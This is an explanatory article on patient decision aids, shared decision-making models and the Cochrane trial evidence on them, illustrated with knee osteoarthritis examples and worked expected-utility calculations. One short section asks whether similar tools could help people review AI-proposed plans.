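# Patient decision aids and shared decision-making as ways to close an expertise gap, and whether they could support human review of AI plans

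## What a patient decision aid is and what it is meant to do

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or web tool for people who face a specific medical decision with more than one reasonable answer. It states the decision, describes the options with their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out which of those benefits and harms matter most to them. Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the results of medical research, has reviewed trials of these aids. Its review, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* (2024), covers 209 trials and 71 decisions, from cancer screening and genetic testing to long-term medicines and surgery.

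A woman's knee hurts on most days because of osteoarthritis, and her surgeon has recommended replacing the joint. No treatment cures the condition, but exercise, painkillers and weight loss can relieve it, and some people who try them put off the operation or never need it. The surgeon knows far more than she does about prostheses, infections and recovery. This is an expertise gap, a difference in relevant knowledge between the party who proposes a course of action and the person who must accept or refuse it.

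Even if she understood the evidence as well as her surgeon does, the best option would still depend on her values as well as the medical evidence. Two people with the same X-ray and the same understanding of the evidence can reasonably choose differently if one wants above all to avoid surgery and the other wants to walk without pain. Such decisions are called preference-sensitive. The surgeon knows more about the evidence but has to learn her values from her. Shared decision-making is the process in which clinician and patient exchange that information, weigh the options and agree on one. Patients use a decision aid before or during that conversation, and Cochrane describes aids as supplementing the consultation rather than replacing it.

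### An aid for the knee, part by part

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) publishes an aid for this decision, *Osteoarthritis of the knee* (2022). It begins by presenting the choice between knee replacement and continued conservative (non-surgical) treatment and briefly describing the disease. Symptoms usually worsen gradually or stay stable for many years, and in some people they come and go. Readers also learn that nobody may force a treatment on them and that they have a right to a second opinion.

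A decision aid then presents the option set, which is the range of alternatives, including doing nothing, that the person deciding gets to see. IQWiG's aid starts with a fairly long list. The conservative treatments are exercise programmes, painkillers, insoles and bandages, weight loss and injections. The surgical ones are total replacement, partial replacement and corrective osteotomy (surgery to correct a misalignment that overloads part of the knee). Partial replacement and osteotomy suit only some patients, and the detailed comparison has just two columns, conservative treatment and knee replacement. Someone narrowed the options before the patient saw the page, and she is unlikely to choose one that was left out.

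The core of the aid is the chance of each outcome, mostly as a number of people out of 100.

| | Conservative treatment | Knee replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | 50 to 80 in 100 have less pain and better function | 70 to 90 in 100 have significantly less pain and considerably better function |
| Later surgery | About 70 in 100 delay surgery by at least two years | 5 to 10 in 100 prostheses need replacing within ten years |
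| Lasting problems | Long-term use of painkiller tablets raises the risk of stomach ulcers | 15 to 20 in 100 still have symptoms; about 5 in 100 have stiffness that needs treatment |
| Serious complications | Joint infection after an injection, very rarely | Joint infection in about 1 in 100; heart attack or stroke in fewer than 1 in 100 |

These figures are not fully comparable. One column reports "less pain" and the other "significantly less pain", and surgeons mostly operate on people whose knees are worse to begin with, so the patient cannot just subtract one number from the other. A second aid for the same decision, *Knee Osteoarthritis* (2016) from Healthwise, a non-profit publisher of health information, gives numbers only for surgery. About 80 in 100 people have less pain after surgery, 3 to 4 in 100 have a serious complication within three months, and about 11 in 100 need the knee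 replaced again. The aid says only that non-surgical treatments work well for some people and may not work as well as surgery in severe cases.

Neither knee aid has a column for no treatment at all. Hoffmann, Beckhaus and Del Mar (2021), in *‘What happens if I do nothing?’*, checked 471 freely available aids and found an explicit option of no active intervention in 270 (57%). Most of the others had a good reason to omit it (a pregnant woman choosing between two methods of delivery must have one of them), and the researchers judged that only 15 had wrongly left it out. Of the 270 aids with the option, 99 gave numbers for what would happen if the patient chose it, and another 77 could have done so but did not.

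The remaining part is the values exercise. IQWiG's version is a page on which the patient writes what she likes and dislikes about each treatment. Healthwise's is more structured. Patients rate five reasons from 0 (not at all important) to 10 (extremely important): relieving the pain, not being limited by it, avoiding surgery, avoiding long-term pain medicine and avoiding a long recovery. They can also add their own. Healthwise doesn't add up the ratings or use them to recommend a treatment. A patient who rates "avoid having knee surgery" a 9 and pain relief a 4 has learned that avoiding surgery matters more to her, and she can tell the surgeon so.

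Healthwise also includes a quiz of five factual questions, with answers at the back, and asks patients which way they are leaning, both before and after they read the facts. It ends with four yes-or-no questions about whether the patient feels sure about the best choice, knows the benefits and risks, knows which of them matter most to her, and has enough support. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Conceptual Framework Underlying Ottawa Patient Decision Aids*, a training chapter from a Canadian centre that develops aids, describes a similar last page, where the knowledge test and a short screen for uncertainty show what the patient still needs before she can decide.

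### How an aid differs from a leaflet and a consent form

A patient decision aid starts from the decision a patient has to make, and the people who write it should have no stake in what she chooses. By contrast, a patient could read a general leaflet about knee replacement, covering the prosthesis, the operation and the weeks of physiotherapy, without realizing that she had a decision to make. *Development of a decision support intervention for family members of adults*, which concerns a less common kind of aid, for relatives deciding whether someone should join a clinical trial, likewise describes aids as going beyond delivering information without encouraging a particular choice. On that view, a good decision is one in which the chosen option matches what an informed person values, so an aid's success is not measured by whether more patients have surgery.

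A consent form usually comes later, after a clinician has recommended a treatment, and records the patient's agreement to it. Even where the law requires the clinician to discuss alternatives, the form deals mainly with whether the patient accepts that one treatment, and a patient may sign it without ever having seen the options side by side.

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration (IPDAS), a volunteer group that sets quality criteria for these tools, lists three aims. An aid should provide facts about the condition and the options, help patients clarify their values, and help them share those values with their clinician and others so that the plan of care fits those values. The third aim means that an aid is also meant to carry information from the patient to the expert.

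### Where aids came from

The earliest aids did recommend an option. They came out of decision analysis, and the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute credits the first of them to the physician Stephen Pauker. The method has three steps. The analyst draws a tree of options, possible outcomes and their probabilities. The patient then puts a value, or utility, on each outcome, for instance by stating what risk of a bad result she would run to escape her present condition. Finally the analyst calculates the expected utility of every option by multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility and adding the products:

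EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The option with the highest total becomes the recommendation, and often the starting point for discussion.

A simplified example, which ignores recovery time and repeat operations, shows how the recommendation depends on the patient's values. Suppose that of 100 knee operations, 80 bring relief, 16 change nothing and 4 end in a serious complication. One patient values relief at 1, her present knee at 0.6 and a complication at 0. Surgery then scores 0.80 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.896, against 0.6 for not operating, so the recommendation is surgery. Another patient, whose knee bothers her very little, values its present state at 0.97. Surgery scores about 0.955 for her, which is lower than 0.97, so the recommendation is not to operate, even though the medical facts are the same.

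Most later developers used the tree to lay out options, outcomes and probabilities, but dropped the calculation and replaced the formal utilities with simpler exercises like the 0-to-10 ratings. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute gives several reasons: people do not choose by maximising expected utility, the formal questions are complex and impractical in most clinics, and errors in measuring utilities often shift the recommendation. In the example, the tipping point is about 0.95, and few people could say with confidence whether they would rate their knee 0.93 or 0.97. In the trials of the 1990s and 2000s, patients received these descriptive aids as interactive videodiscs, audiotapes with booklets, and videos.

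### What the standards require

By 2003 there was evidence that decision aids could change what patients chose. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, cite fewer hysterectomies and fewer operations for herniated discs once patients knew of the non-surgical options. This seemed good as long as the aids were unbiased, but a biased aid could steer patients towards the wrong choice, and no standards existed to stop developers from slanting them. Researchers founded IPDAS in 2003. It first produced a 74-item checklist, then a 47-item scoring instrument, and later a much shorter set of minimum standards. In 2016 Washington State launched the first programme to certify aids against the IPDAS criteria, and clinicians there who use a certified aid gain extra legal protection.

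The current version is IPDAS 5.0. Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, report how 202 participants from 26 countries agreed on it over two rounds of voting. A change had to win 66% agreement in each of four groups of voters (patients, health professionals, researchers and policy makers), according to Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*. The criteria fall into three tiers:

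- **Seven qualifying criteria** decide whether something is a decision aid at all. It must describe the health condition, state the decision, identify its audience, list the options (with "wait and see" where relevant), and describe both benefits and harms. It must also either ask patients which features matter most to them or describe what living with the consequences is like.
- **Ten essential criteria** guard against harmful bias. Seven apply to every aid: use of the best available evidence, an account of how future users took part in development, balanced presentation, a plain statement of who paid, full citations, a date and an update policy. The other three apply only to screening, and one of them requires a description of what follows when a test finds something that would never have caused trouble.
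- **Fifty-four enhancing criteria** are desirable extras.

Some of the most familiar features of decision aids, including numerical probabilities and an explicit values exercise, are only in the bottom tier. Stacey and colleagues now list a statement of how uncertain the probabilities are among the enhancing criteria, though it used to be essential. An aid can therefore meet every compulsory criterion without giving any percentages.

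Developers often include more than the minimum, though unevenly. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute lists the components of selected aids tested in trials. Aids built on the institute's own framework usually give outcome probabilities and include an explicit values exercise. Five video and videodisc aids on the list, for decisions about the heart, the prostate and the back, give probabilities and other patients' experiences but have no explicit values exercise. Patients using them have to work out their values on their own, even though the main purpose of a decision aid is to help them make a choice that fits those values.

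Compliance with the bias criteria is also uneven. In *Minimum standards for the certification of patient decision support*, Newcombe, Politi and colleagues scored 30 aids against an earlier proposed set of standards. Twenty-five met all the qualifying criteria, but only three met those for certification. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* (2026) found that 24 of 51 aids (47%) met all seven general essential criteria. The samples and rules differ, so the two results do not show a trend. In the 2026 appraisal, 96% of the aids presented benefits and harms in a balanced way, but only 67% gave an update policy and 76% gave the source of funding. Without these details, patients have little way to judge whether the numbers are current or who paid for them.

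### How researchers measure whether aids work

Most of the evidence on patient decision aids comes from randomized trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to receive either an aid or usual care. The groups should then be alike in other respects, so a later difference between them probably comes from the aid. Cochrane's definition of usual care can mean general information, a risk assessment, a summary of a clinical guideline, material on an unrelated topic, or nothing. It is easier for an aid to show an advantage over nothing than over a good leaflet.

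For results on a scale, researchers report a mean difference, which is the average in one group minus the average in the other. If people with an aid average 60 out of 100 on a test of facts about their decision, and people without one average 50, the mean difference is 10 points. For results that either happen or do not, researchers report a risk ratio, which is the share of people with the result in one group divided by the share in the other. If 40 in 100 people with an aid estimate their chances correctly, compared with 20 in 100 people without one, the risk ratio is 2. It would also be 2 if the shares were 2 in 100 and 1 in 100, so a ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the share in the group that had no aid.

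A trial studies a sample of people, and its result would be slightly different with another sample. The 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range around the result. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. A mean difference of 10 with an interval from 7 to 13 is fairly precise. If the interval ran from −2 to 22, the data would also be compatible with no effect, because the range includes 0. For a risk ratio, no effect corresponds to 1 instead of 0.

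Reviewers who pool many trials also rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The rating reflects how much they trust the pooled result, and the evidence for a large effect can still be weak. For example, Cochrane has only moderate confidence in its finding on whether patients' choices match their values, because few of the trials reported results on that outcome.

### The same gap with a different expert

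An AI plan is a sequence of actions that an AI system proposes and a person sees before the system carries it out. In plan review, a person reads the plan and approves, changes or rejects it. Like a patient considering a surgeon's proposal, the reviewer may face an expertise gap, knowing much less than the plan draws on. Could a tool built like a decision aid help, or do such tools work only where the options are few and well understood?

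## The shared decision-making model and how it divides a decision

In the 1990s more and more writers on medicine recommended shared decision-making, often without defining it clearly. Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, gave it four characteristics:

1. At least two people take part, the physician and the patient.
2. Both of them share information.
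3. Both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment.
4. They reach an agreement on the treatment to implement.

The agreement in the fourth item can be fairly weak. *Shared Decision Making, Paternalism and Patient Choice* (Sandman and Munthe, 2009) quotes a passage from the 1997 paper in which physician and patient only have to endorse the treatment as the one to carry out, not believe it is the best one. A decision therefore still counts as shared if a surgeon who would rather operate on a painful knee agrees to six months of exercise.

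Charles and colleagues had in mind a potentially life-threatening illness with several treatments whose possible outcomes differ, and with substantial uncertainty. Two years later, *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?* (Charles, Whelan and Gafni, 1999) contrasted this with a patient who has a rash that a simple routine treatment works for. In that case, the doctor has no compelling reason to ask how the patient would like to make the decision. Shared decision-making is most needed when the stakes are high, no single treatment is right, and the patient will live with the result.

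### Three ways to divide the work

The same three researchers returned to the model in *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999) and divided a treatment decision into three steps. During information exchange, the physician and patient share facts and preferences. During deliberation, they discuss which treatment they prefer. Someone then decides which treatment to implement. These steps often overlap or repeat in a real consultation, but separating them makes it possible to compare shared decision-making with two rival models. The comparison below follows a table in *Clinical Decision Making and Outcome in Routine Care*, the protocol for a study of people with severe mental illness.

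| | Paternalistic model | Shared model | Informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Doctor to patient, the minimum that informed consent requires | Both ways: medical information from the doctor, preferences from the patient | Doctor to patient, everything needed for the decision |
| Deliberation | The doctor weighs the treatments, sometimes with colleagues | The two weigh them together and may involve other people | The patient weighs them and may ask other people for advice |
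| Decision | Doctor | Doctor and patient | Patient |

Paternalism rests on the assumption that a doctor can pick the best treatment without learning what the patient cares about. Charles and colleagues list several reasons why it lost support, including consumerism, the women's movement, laws on patients' rights, and the finding that doctors in different areas treated similar patients differently. If treatment depends partly on where a patient lives, medical evidence can't be the only thing that determines the doctor's choice.

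In the informed model, the doctor gives the patient the facts and then takes no further part in the decision. Charles and colleagues quote Eddy, a doctor who favours this approach, on two women who understand the outcomes equally well and choose differently. He thinks both are right, because "'correct' is defined separately for each woman", and that nobody should try to change either woman's mind. Critics object that this gives the professional too small a role. *Asking the right questions*, an article about older patients with advanced kidney disease, adds that the model demands a lot of patients, who often struggle to decide by themselves.

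In the shared model, unlike the others, the doctor may also have a preference about the treatment and is expected to state it and give reasons. This creates difficulties that the four characteristics don't settle. *Sharing a medical decision* lists several still under debate, including whether the doctor may use rhetoric to persuade the patient, whether the two may bargain, and who has the authority to decide. The bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, whose objection appears in *Premature consent and patient duties*, hold that approval and authorization belong to the patient and can't be shared.

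For an operation this objection seems right, since a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. The surgeon and patient can still share the reasoning that leads to her answer. Sandman and Munthe show that a good deal of sharing is possible even when one party makes the final decision. A doctor and patient can discuss every fact, preference and reason before one of them decides. Sandman and Munthe regard a joint decision as the ideal, but they accept that consensus often won't come and consider a compromise led by the professional a strong alternative.

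Charles and colleagues also accepted departures from their own model. In their 1999 papers, they describe hybrid models and consultations that shift from one model to another partway through. A patient who expects to share the decision may learn enough during the conversation to make it alone, so Charles and colleagues advise doctors to keep checking how much of a role the patient wants.

### The three-talk model

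*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) gives clinicians a short guide, intended for training, to making decisions with a patient. The model revises one from 2012 and has three parts, called team talk, option talk and decision talk.

In team talk, the clinician tells the patient that there is a choice, offers to help her make it, and asks about her goals. The suggested script is "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best." The surgeon treating the woman with the painful knee has already recommended a new joint, so in team talk he or she goes back a step and tells her that continued non-surgical treatment is also reasonable. The surgeon then asks what she hopes to get from treatment. She might want to go hiking again, or only to sleep through the night, and her answer affects which options are worth comparing.

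In option talk, the clinician compares the alternatives by discussing the harms and benefits of each, following what researchers know about explaining risk. Elwyn and colleagues place patient decision aids in this step. A table of outcomes per 100 people, like the one in the German knee aid, presents part of the comparison to the patient before or during the visit.

Decision talk begins with a request such as "Tell me what matters most to you for this decision." The clinician helps the patient move from her initial preferences, which she may have formed before she knew much about the options, to informed ones. Guided by the clinician's experience, they then reach a decision that reflects those informed preferences. Although the parts are numbered, the diagram lets clinicians move back and forth between them, and Elwyn and colleagues expect that many patients will need more than one visit.

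To develop the model, the team first invited 30 people to comment on a draft. Of the 19 who did, 11 had clinical qualifications and eight were researchers. One complained that the draft had lost the essential point that there is a decision to be made, and the final version restores it as a task in team talk. Next, 153 people from mailing lists and online groups completed a survey. Most were researchers or health professionals, and only seven described themselves as patients. Finally, the team surveyed clinicians in six specialties in Britain and the United States, and 316 responded, 22% of those invited. Of these clinicians, 67% agreed that the model was easy to understand, 65% that it could introduce others to shared decision-making, and 59% that it could help in practice.

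These figures measure acceptance. Nobody in the study used the revised model with a patient, so the results can't show whether patients whose clinicians follow it understand more or make choices that suit them better. The figures probably also overstate acceptance somewhat, because the key informants included people who wrote the 2012 version, and clinicians who dislike shared decision-making may have been less likely to answer the survey. Elwyn and colleagues acknowledge that patients had little input.

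### Who supplies the probabilities and who supplies the values

The expected-utility calculation in the earliest decision aids makes the division of labour precise. For an option *a* with possible outcomes *o*, it reads:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

This is the earlier sum in shorter notation. The clinician supplies P, the probability of each outcome under that option, and the patient supplies u, the utility of each outcome to her. *Clinical decision-making*, a paper on physicians' preferences and experiences, describes the shared model in nearly the same terms, with the doctor providing medical information and the patient providing "information about health utilities."

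Take an invented case with round numbers. An operation brings relief to 70 in 100 people and a serious complication to 5, and leaves the other 25 as they were. Exercise brings relief to 40 in 100, leaves 60 as they were and causes no complications. Let relief be worth 1, no change 0, and a serious complication −c, where c is a number that only the patient can provide. Then:

EU(operation) = 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.05 × (−c) = 0.70 − 0.05c

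EU(exercise) = 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.40

The operation and exercise score the same when 0.05c = 0.30, which gives c = 6. The operation scores higher than exercise for a patient who considers a complication twice as bad as relief is good (c = 2, operation score 0.60), and lower for one who considers it ten times as bad (c = 10, operation score 0.20).

Out of 100 people, the operation relieves 30 more than exercise does and seriously harms 5, so the 6 is the number of extra cases of relief for each serious complication. The patient has to judge whether that trade is good enough, which only requires knowing whether her own c is above or below 6. Someone who puts it near 2 or near 20 can be confident of the answer without formal measurement. Utilities are hard to measure, which led most developers to abandon the calculation, but this difficulty matters mainly for people whose c is close to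 6.

The tipping point depends on the clinician's numbers. If this surgeon's complication rate is 10 in 100 rather than 5, with relief still at 70, it drops from 6 to 3. A patient with c = 4 should then choose exercise instead of the operation, even though her values haven't changed. Neither the patient nor the clinician can work out the answer alone, which is the best argument for a two-way exchange of information.

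Either the doctor or the patient could do the adding up in this formula. Gafni, Charles and Whelan, in *The physician–patient encounter* (1998), compare two arrangements. In one, the doctor learns the patient's preferences and decides for her as a "perfect agent". In the other, the doctor gives the patient the information and she decides. In theory both lead to the same treatment. Gafni and colleagues argue that the second is easier to achieve, though not easy, because there are better ways to give patients medical information than to give doctors each patient's preferences. A decision aid is one way to give patients that information. Its publisher can write down the probabilities once for thousands of readers, but someone has to ask each patient about her values.

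Sandman and Munthe think one of the two arrangements can be better than the other even when both lead to the same treatment. They describe an oncologist, Leila, who asks her patient Sara about her preferences and then decides on a mastectomy, which is what Sara wanted. Sara had no further say and never authorised Leila to decide for her. On their account, Leila acted paternalistically even though she chose correctly, because autonomy includes control over the decision as well as getting an outcome one likes. Expected utility leaves out that control because it assigns value only to outcomes.

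### Whether facts and values come apart

The calculation assumes that the patient already has a u and can report it, but often she doesn't. Few people have considered how bad a joint infection would be before a surgeon mentions one. Suppose a patient is very afraid of complications at first and puts c at 10. The surgeon describes what the common ones involve and how doctors treat them, and by the end of the visit she puts c at 4. The calculation now favors surgery instead of exercise. She may understand complications better, or the surgeon's calm manner may have persuaded her, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

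Defenders of the model can answer that it never required ready-made preferences. Elwyn and colleagues made the change from initial to informed preferences part of decision talk, and the formula only requires values to be settled by the time of the choice. Sandman and Munthe describe how the clinician can help without taking over, by offering several interpretations of what the patient seems to care about and letting the patient pick the one that fits. Decision aids contain values exercises for the same purpose, and researchers have tested those in experiments. This answer successfully defends shared decision-making, but it makes the division of the decision less clean, because the clinician, who supplies the probabilities P, now also helps form the patient's utilities u.

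Another difficulty arises earlier, when someone chooses which outcomes to list. The knee example listed relief, no change and serious complications, but left out the weeks of recovery that everyone has after an operation. A patient with c = 2 scored the operation at 0.60. If she runs a small shop by herself and a long recovery would lower that score by 0.25, the operation falls to 0.35, below exercise at 0.40. The original example therefore gave her the wrong answer even though all its probabilities were correct. Whoever drew up the list had decided that recovery time wasn't important enough to include, which is a value judgement. Defining "relief" requires a similar judgement, since someone has to decide how much less pain counts.

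Clinicians can also shape the comparison by how they describe the options. *Multidisciplinary team decision-making in cancer and the absent patient*, a qualitative study of the meetings at which specialists discuss treatment, found that team members recognised that the clinician who presents the choice may frame the options to fit his or her own view of what is best. They also recognised that choosing who speaks to the patient therefore amounts to choosing the recommendation. The study cannot show how often this happens, but the specialists were describing their own practice.

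Part of the remedy is to ask about goals before listing outcomes, as team talk requires. The shop owner would then mention her shop, and the surgeon could add recovery time to the comparison. The American knee aid similarly invites patients to add their own reasons to the printed ones. But patients can only add what occurs to them, and many have never had an operation. They also depend on the expert for the probability of any outcome they add, and the expert may not know that probability if no trial measured the outcome. So patients can partly correct the list, but the clinician or the developer of the aid remains mostly responsible for it.

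### Patients who want the clinician to decide

Some patients would rather not decide at all, and pressing them to do so seems to disregard their wishes. *Shared Decision-Making. A Primer for Clinicians* (Elwyn, Gulbrandsen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by contrasting two patients. One is a 35-year-old researcher with breast cancer who wants to preserve her fertility and expects to be in control. The other is a 77-year-old pensioner who has trouble with reading and numbers, must choose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer, and may prefer guidance. Some patients even take an invitation to share the decision as a sign that the clinician lacks knowledge or is avoiding responsibility.

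In the 2017 paper, Elwyn and colleagues reply that wanting information is different from wanting responsibility. They say patients may want to hear about the options without carrying the whole burden of the decision, and that shared decision-making accommodates this. Research on patients with Parkinson's disease supports the distinction. *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making* found that patients' wish to exchange information and deliberate was more or less constant, while the amount of control they wanted over the final decision varied. Many patients are also willing to share the decision. *Clinician and cancer patient views on patient participation in treatment decision-making* found that a large majority of both clinicians and cancer patients preferred a shared process.

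In the formula, a patient who defers can still supply u and let the clinician calculate the sum. The 2025 primer recommends something close to this. Clinicians should assure patients that they won't have to decide alone, and should be willing to recommend a treatment if asked, but only after learning about the patient's circumstances and point of view. Sandman and Munthe would also require that the patient hand over the decision explicitly and beforehand, with adequate information and without pressure, and be able to take it back.

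The reply works less well for someone who wants neither to decide nor to talk about what matters to her. The clinician then has to guess u from visible cues such as her age, her job and how worried she looks, and the result is close to the paternalistic model even if everyone is content with it. The primer, written by 25 contributors from 13 countries, also concludes that consensus is welcome but need not be the goal, which loosens the third and fourth characteristics in the original 1997 definition.

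### What the clinician has to bring

Before the patient can choose the best option, someone has to decide which options to offer. Charles and colleagues briefly state that doctors must know of the available treatments and be able to identify and explain them. Wirtz, Cribb and Barber, whose criticism Sandman and Munthe discuss, call putting together the set of options the "framing problem" and object that the 1997 model does not deal with it. The 2025 primer calls the choice of which options to offer "critical and complex" but explicitly leaves open how best to arrive at a reasonable range.

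Clinicians have good reasons to control the range of options. According to Sandman and Munthe, a doctor who has already excluded unacceptable treatments can accept any choice from the rest without breaking professional standards. Other influences have less to do with the patient's interests. Elwyn and colleagues note in the primer that laws, insurers' policies and guidelines limit what health systems offer, and that clinicians' habits and biases affect how they present the options. In the knee example, exercise is best for a patient with c = 10. If nobody mentions it, she compares the operation at 0.20 with doing nothing at 0 and agrees to surgery.

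The other requirement is that the clinician is trying to help. In *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, Brown (2025) asks when a patient is justified in relying on a doctor whose evidence she cannot assess. Drawing on the philosopher Fricker, Brown says the doctor must know the evidence, be conscientious, be humble about the limits of that knowledge, and have good intentions towards the patient. Relying on such a doctor need not threaten the patient's autonomy, because she can treat the doctor's word as evidence and weigh how reliable it is. But Brown argues that real doctors' expertise is likely to fall short of this standard in several ways, and that patients can in practice do little except defer, whether or not they know about the shortcomings.

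The formula does not protect the patient from a wrong probability. Suppose a surgeon who prefers to operate tells the patient with c = 10 that serious complications affect 2 in 100 people, when the true figure is 5. Her calculation now gives the operation 0.50 instead of 0.20. Exercise scores 0.40, so she chooses surgery. Her stated values are honest and her arithmetic is correct, so checking them would not reveal the error. To find it, she needs a source of probabilities other than the surgeon, such as a second opinion or a decision aid written by people who gain nothing from the operation.

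## Randomized trials of decision aids against usual care

A decision aid can make a patient less dependent on her surgeon's numbers only if she understands the numbers it gives her. Researchers have tested this in many randomized trials. Cochrane first published its review of these trials in 2003, and the latest update, by Dawn Stacey and colleagues in January 2024, covers trials published up to March 2022, with 107,698 participants. Twenty-two trials dealt with cardiovascular treatments, 17 with screening for colorectal cancer, and nine with joint replacement, the decision facing the woman with the painful knee.

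Henrard (2024), a Belgian general practitioner, appraised the review independently in *Utiliser des outils d’aide à la décision pour les patients en pratique*. He counts 106 trials from the United States. Of the aids, 89 were on paper and 70 on a computer, and 33 included audio or video.

The review excludes trials with hypothetical choices and trials that compare one aid with another, as Henrard also notes. Participants had to face a real decision for themselves, or for a child or relative they represented. *Should a colon cancer screening decision aid include the option of no testing?* (Griffith, Fichter and colleagues, 2008), for example, compared two versions of a video aid that differed only in whether they included two men, one of whom had decided against screening. Because the review leaves out such comparisons, its pooled results can show that aids do better than usual care but not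 which part of an aid helps.

The reviewers also excluded tools designed to obtain a patient's informed consent to a recommended option. Consent of this kind is the medical situation closest to plan review, where there is often only one proposal. The 209 trials instead tested whether people understand and choose better when an aid sets out the alternatives.

### The pooled results

The trials used different knowledge tests, so the reviewers converted every result to a knowledge score from 0 to 100. They then averaged the trials with a random-effects model, which allows for the possibility that some aids really do work better than others. If trial *i* found a difference dᵢ, the pooled difference is:

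d = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

Here sᵢ² is the trial's sampling variance, which is smaller in larger trials, and τ² is the variance of the true effects between trials. Larger trials get more weight, but the difference in weight shrinks as τ² grows. The confidence interval around d is for the average effect, not for the effect of the next aid, which may work much better or worse than average.

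| Outcome | Aid compared with usual care (95% interval) | Trials; people | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score | 11.90 points higher (10.60 to 13.19) | 107; 25,492 | High |
| Accurate risk perception | Risk ratio 1.94 (1.61 to 2.34) | 25; 7,796 | High |
| Informed values-choice congruence | Risk ratio 1.75 (1.44 to 2.13) | 21; 9,377 | Moderate |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.02 points lower (7.74 to 12.31) | 58; 12,104 | High |
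| Feeling unclear about one's values | 7.86 points lower (6.02 to 9.69) | 55; 11,880 | High |
| Clinician controls the decision | Risk ratio 0.72 (0.59 to 0.88) | 21; 4,348 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference: −1.23 points (−3.05 to 0.59) | 22; 3,707 | High |

Cochrane rated 34 of the 209 trials at high risk of bias on at least one item. More often, the published reports left out information the reviewers needed to judge the risk. In 161 trials it was unclear whether participants and staff knew who had received the aid, and in 100 it was unclear whether the researchers had reported everything they set out to measure.

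Researchers can hardly keep patients from knowing whether they received a decision aid. This is a minor problem for a knowledge test, since knowing that you got the aid doesn't tell you the right answers. It's more serious for the two rows about feelings, because a patient who has just used a tool meant to make her feel informed may say she does partly out of politeness.

According to Henrard, the trials also vary widely in their populations and aids, and the reviewers cared more about whether effects went in the same direction than whether they were the same size. The findings hold up well by that standard, because the 104 trials added in 2024 found effects in the same direction as the 105 older ones.

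Aids take up little of the clinician's time. Using one during the consultation lengthened it by 1.5 minutes (0.79 to 2.20), and Henrard suggests this may be because clinicians needed practice. An aid that patients used beforehand made no clear difference to the consultation's length, though only five trials with 420 people measured this.

The regret result is less reassuring than it looks, because regret in Henrard's table was about 15 out of 100 in both groups and had little room to fall. Patients who never heard of an alternative also have little reason to regret missing it.

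### The gap that remains

Decision aids nearly double the share of people who judge their chances correctly, but from a low starting point. An *Evidence Bulletin* on the review reports a rise from 281 to 532 people per 1,000. Congruence, which means making an informed choice in line with one's values, rises from 295 to 481 per 1,000. Henrard gives the same figures as percentages. Even with an aid, 468 people in 1,000 still misjudge their chances, and 519 in 1,000 do not make a congruent choice.

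These figures don't exactly match the risk ratios in the table. For congruence, 481 divided by 295 is 1.63, but the table gives 1.75, presumably because the model weights the trials instead of adding up all their patients.

The *Evidence Bulletin* reports an average knowledge score of 55.6 out of 100 with usual care and about 67.5 with an aid, while Henrard's table gives 58.6 and 70.3. In both sources, people who have used an aid still get roughly three in ten questions wrong. The bulletin's numbers imply that aids close about 27% of the gap between usual care and a perfect score in knowledge, 35% in risk perception and 26% in congruence.

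Older people, who have to make many of the hardest medical decisions, may gain less from decision aids. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, a meta-analysis of studies in people aged 65 and over, found that knowledge improved by only 6.50 points, with a wide interval from 0.76 to 12.25.

Decision aids reduce the share of patients who leave the decision to the clinician, from 25.7% to 18.8% in Henrard's table. Some patients may prefer to let the clinician decide, so the share is unlikely to reach zero.

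### What a knowledge score measures

Some emergency patients with chest pain seem to have a low risk of a heart attack. They can stay for observation and further heart tests, or go home and see a doctor as outpatients. Erik Hess, who led a trial on this decision, told Medical Xpress (2016) that testing low-risk patients often produces false alarms, which then lead to invasive procedures, so staying may be less safe than it sounds.

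*Shared decision making in patients with low risk chest pain* (Hess, Hollander and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial of 898 patients in six American emergency departments. For 451 patients, the doctor used an aid called Chest Pain Choice to discuss their risk of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) over the next 45 days and their options. The other 447 had an ordinary consultation. In the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of the Chest Pain Choice decision aid in emergency department patients*, the main outcome was patients' knowledge of that risk and their options, with a survey planned immediately after the visit.

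Patients with the aid got 4.2 questions right on average, and those without it got 3.6. The test had eight questions, according to Relias Media's *Quick Decision Aid Reduces Unnecessary Care for Some Chest Pain Patients*, so the reported mean difference of 0.66 questions is about eight percentage points. Even with the aid, patients missed nearly half of the questions, minutes after a doctor had gone through the answers with them.

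Yet Hess and colleagues report that fewer patients in the aid group went to an observation unit, and that the aid caused no major cardiac events. A knowledge gain of two-thirds of a question seems too small to explain why fewer patients went for observation. The aid also required doctors to state the risk and to present going home as a real option, which may have mattered as much as what the patients learned.

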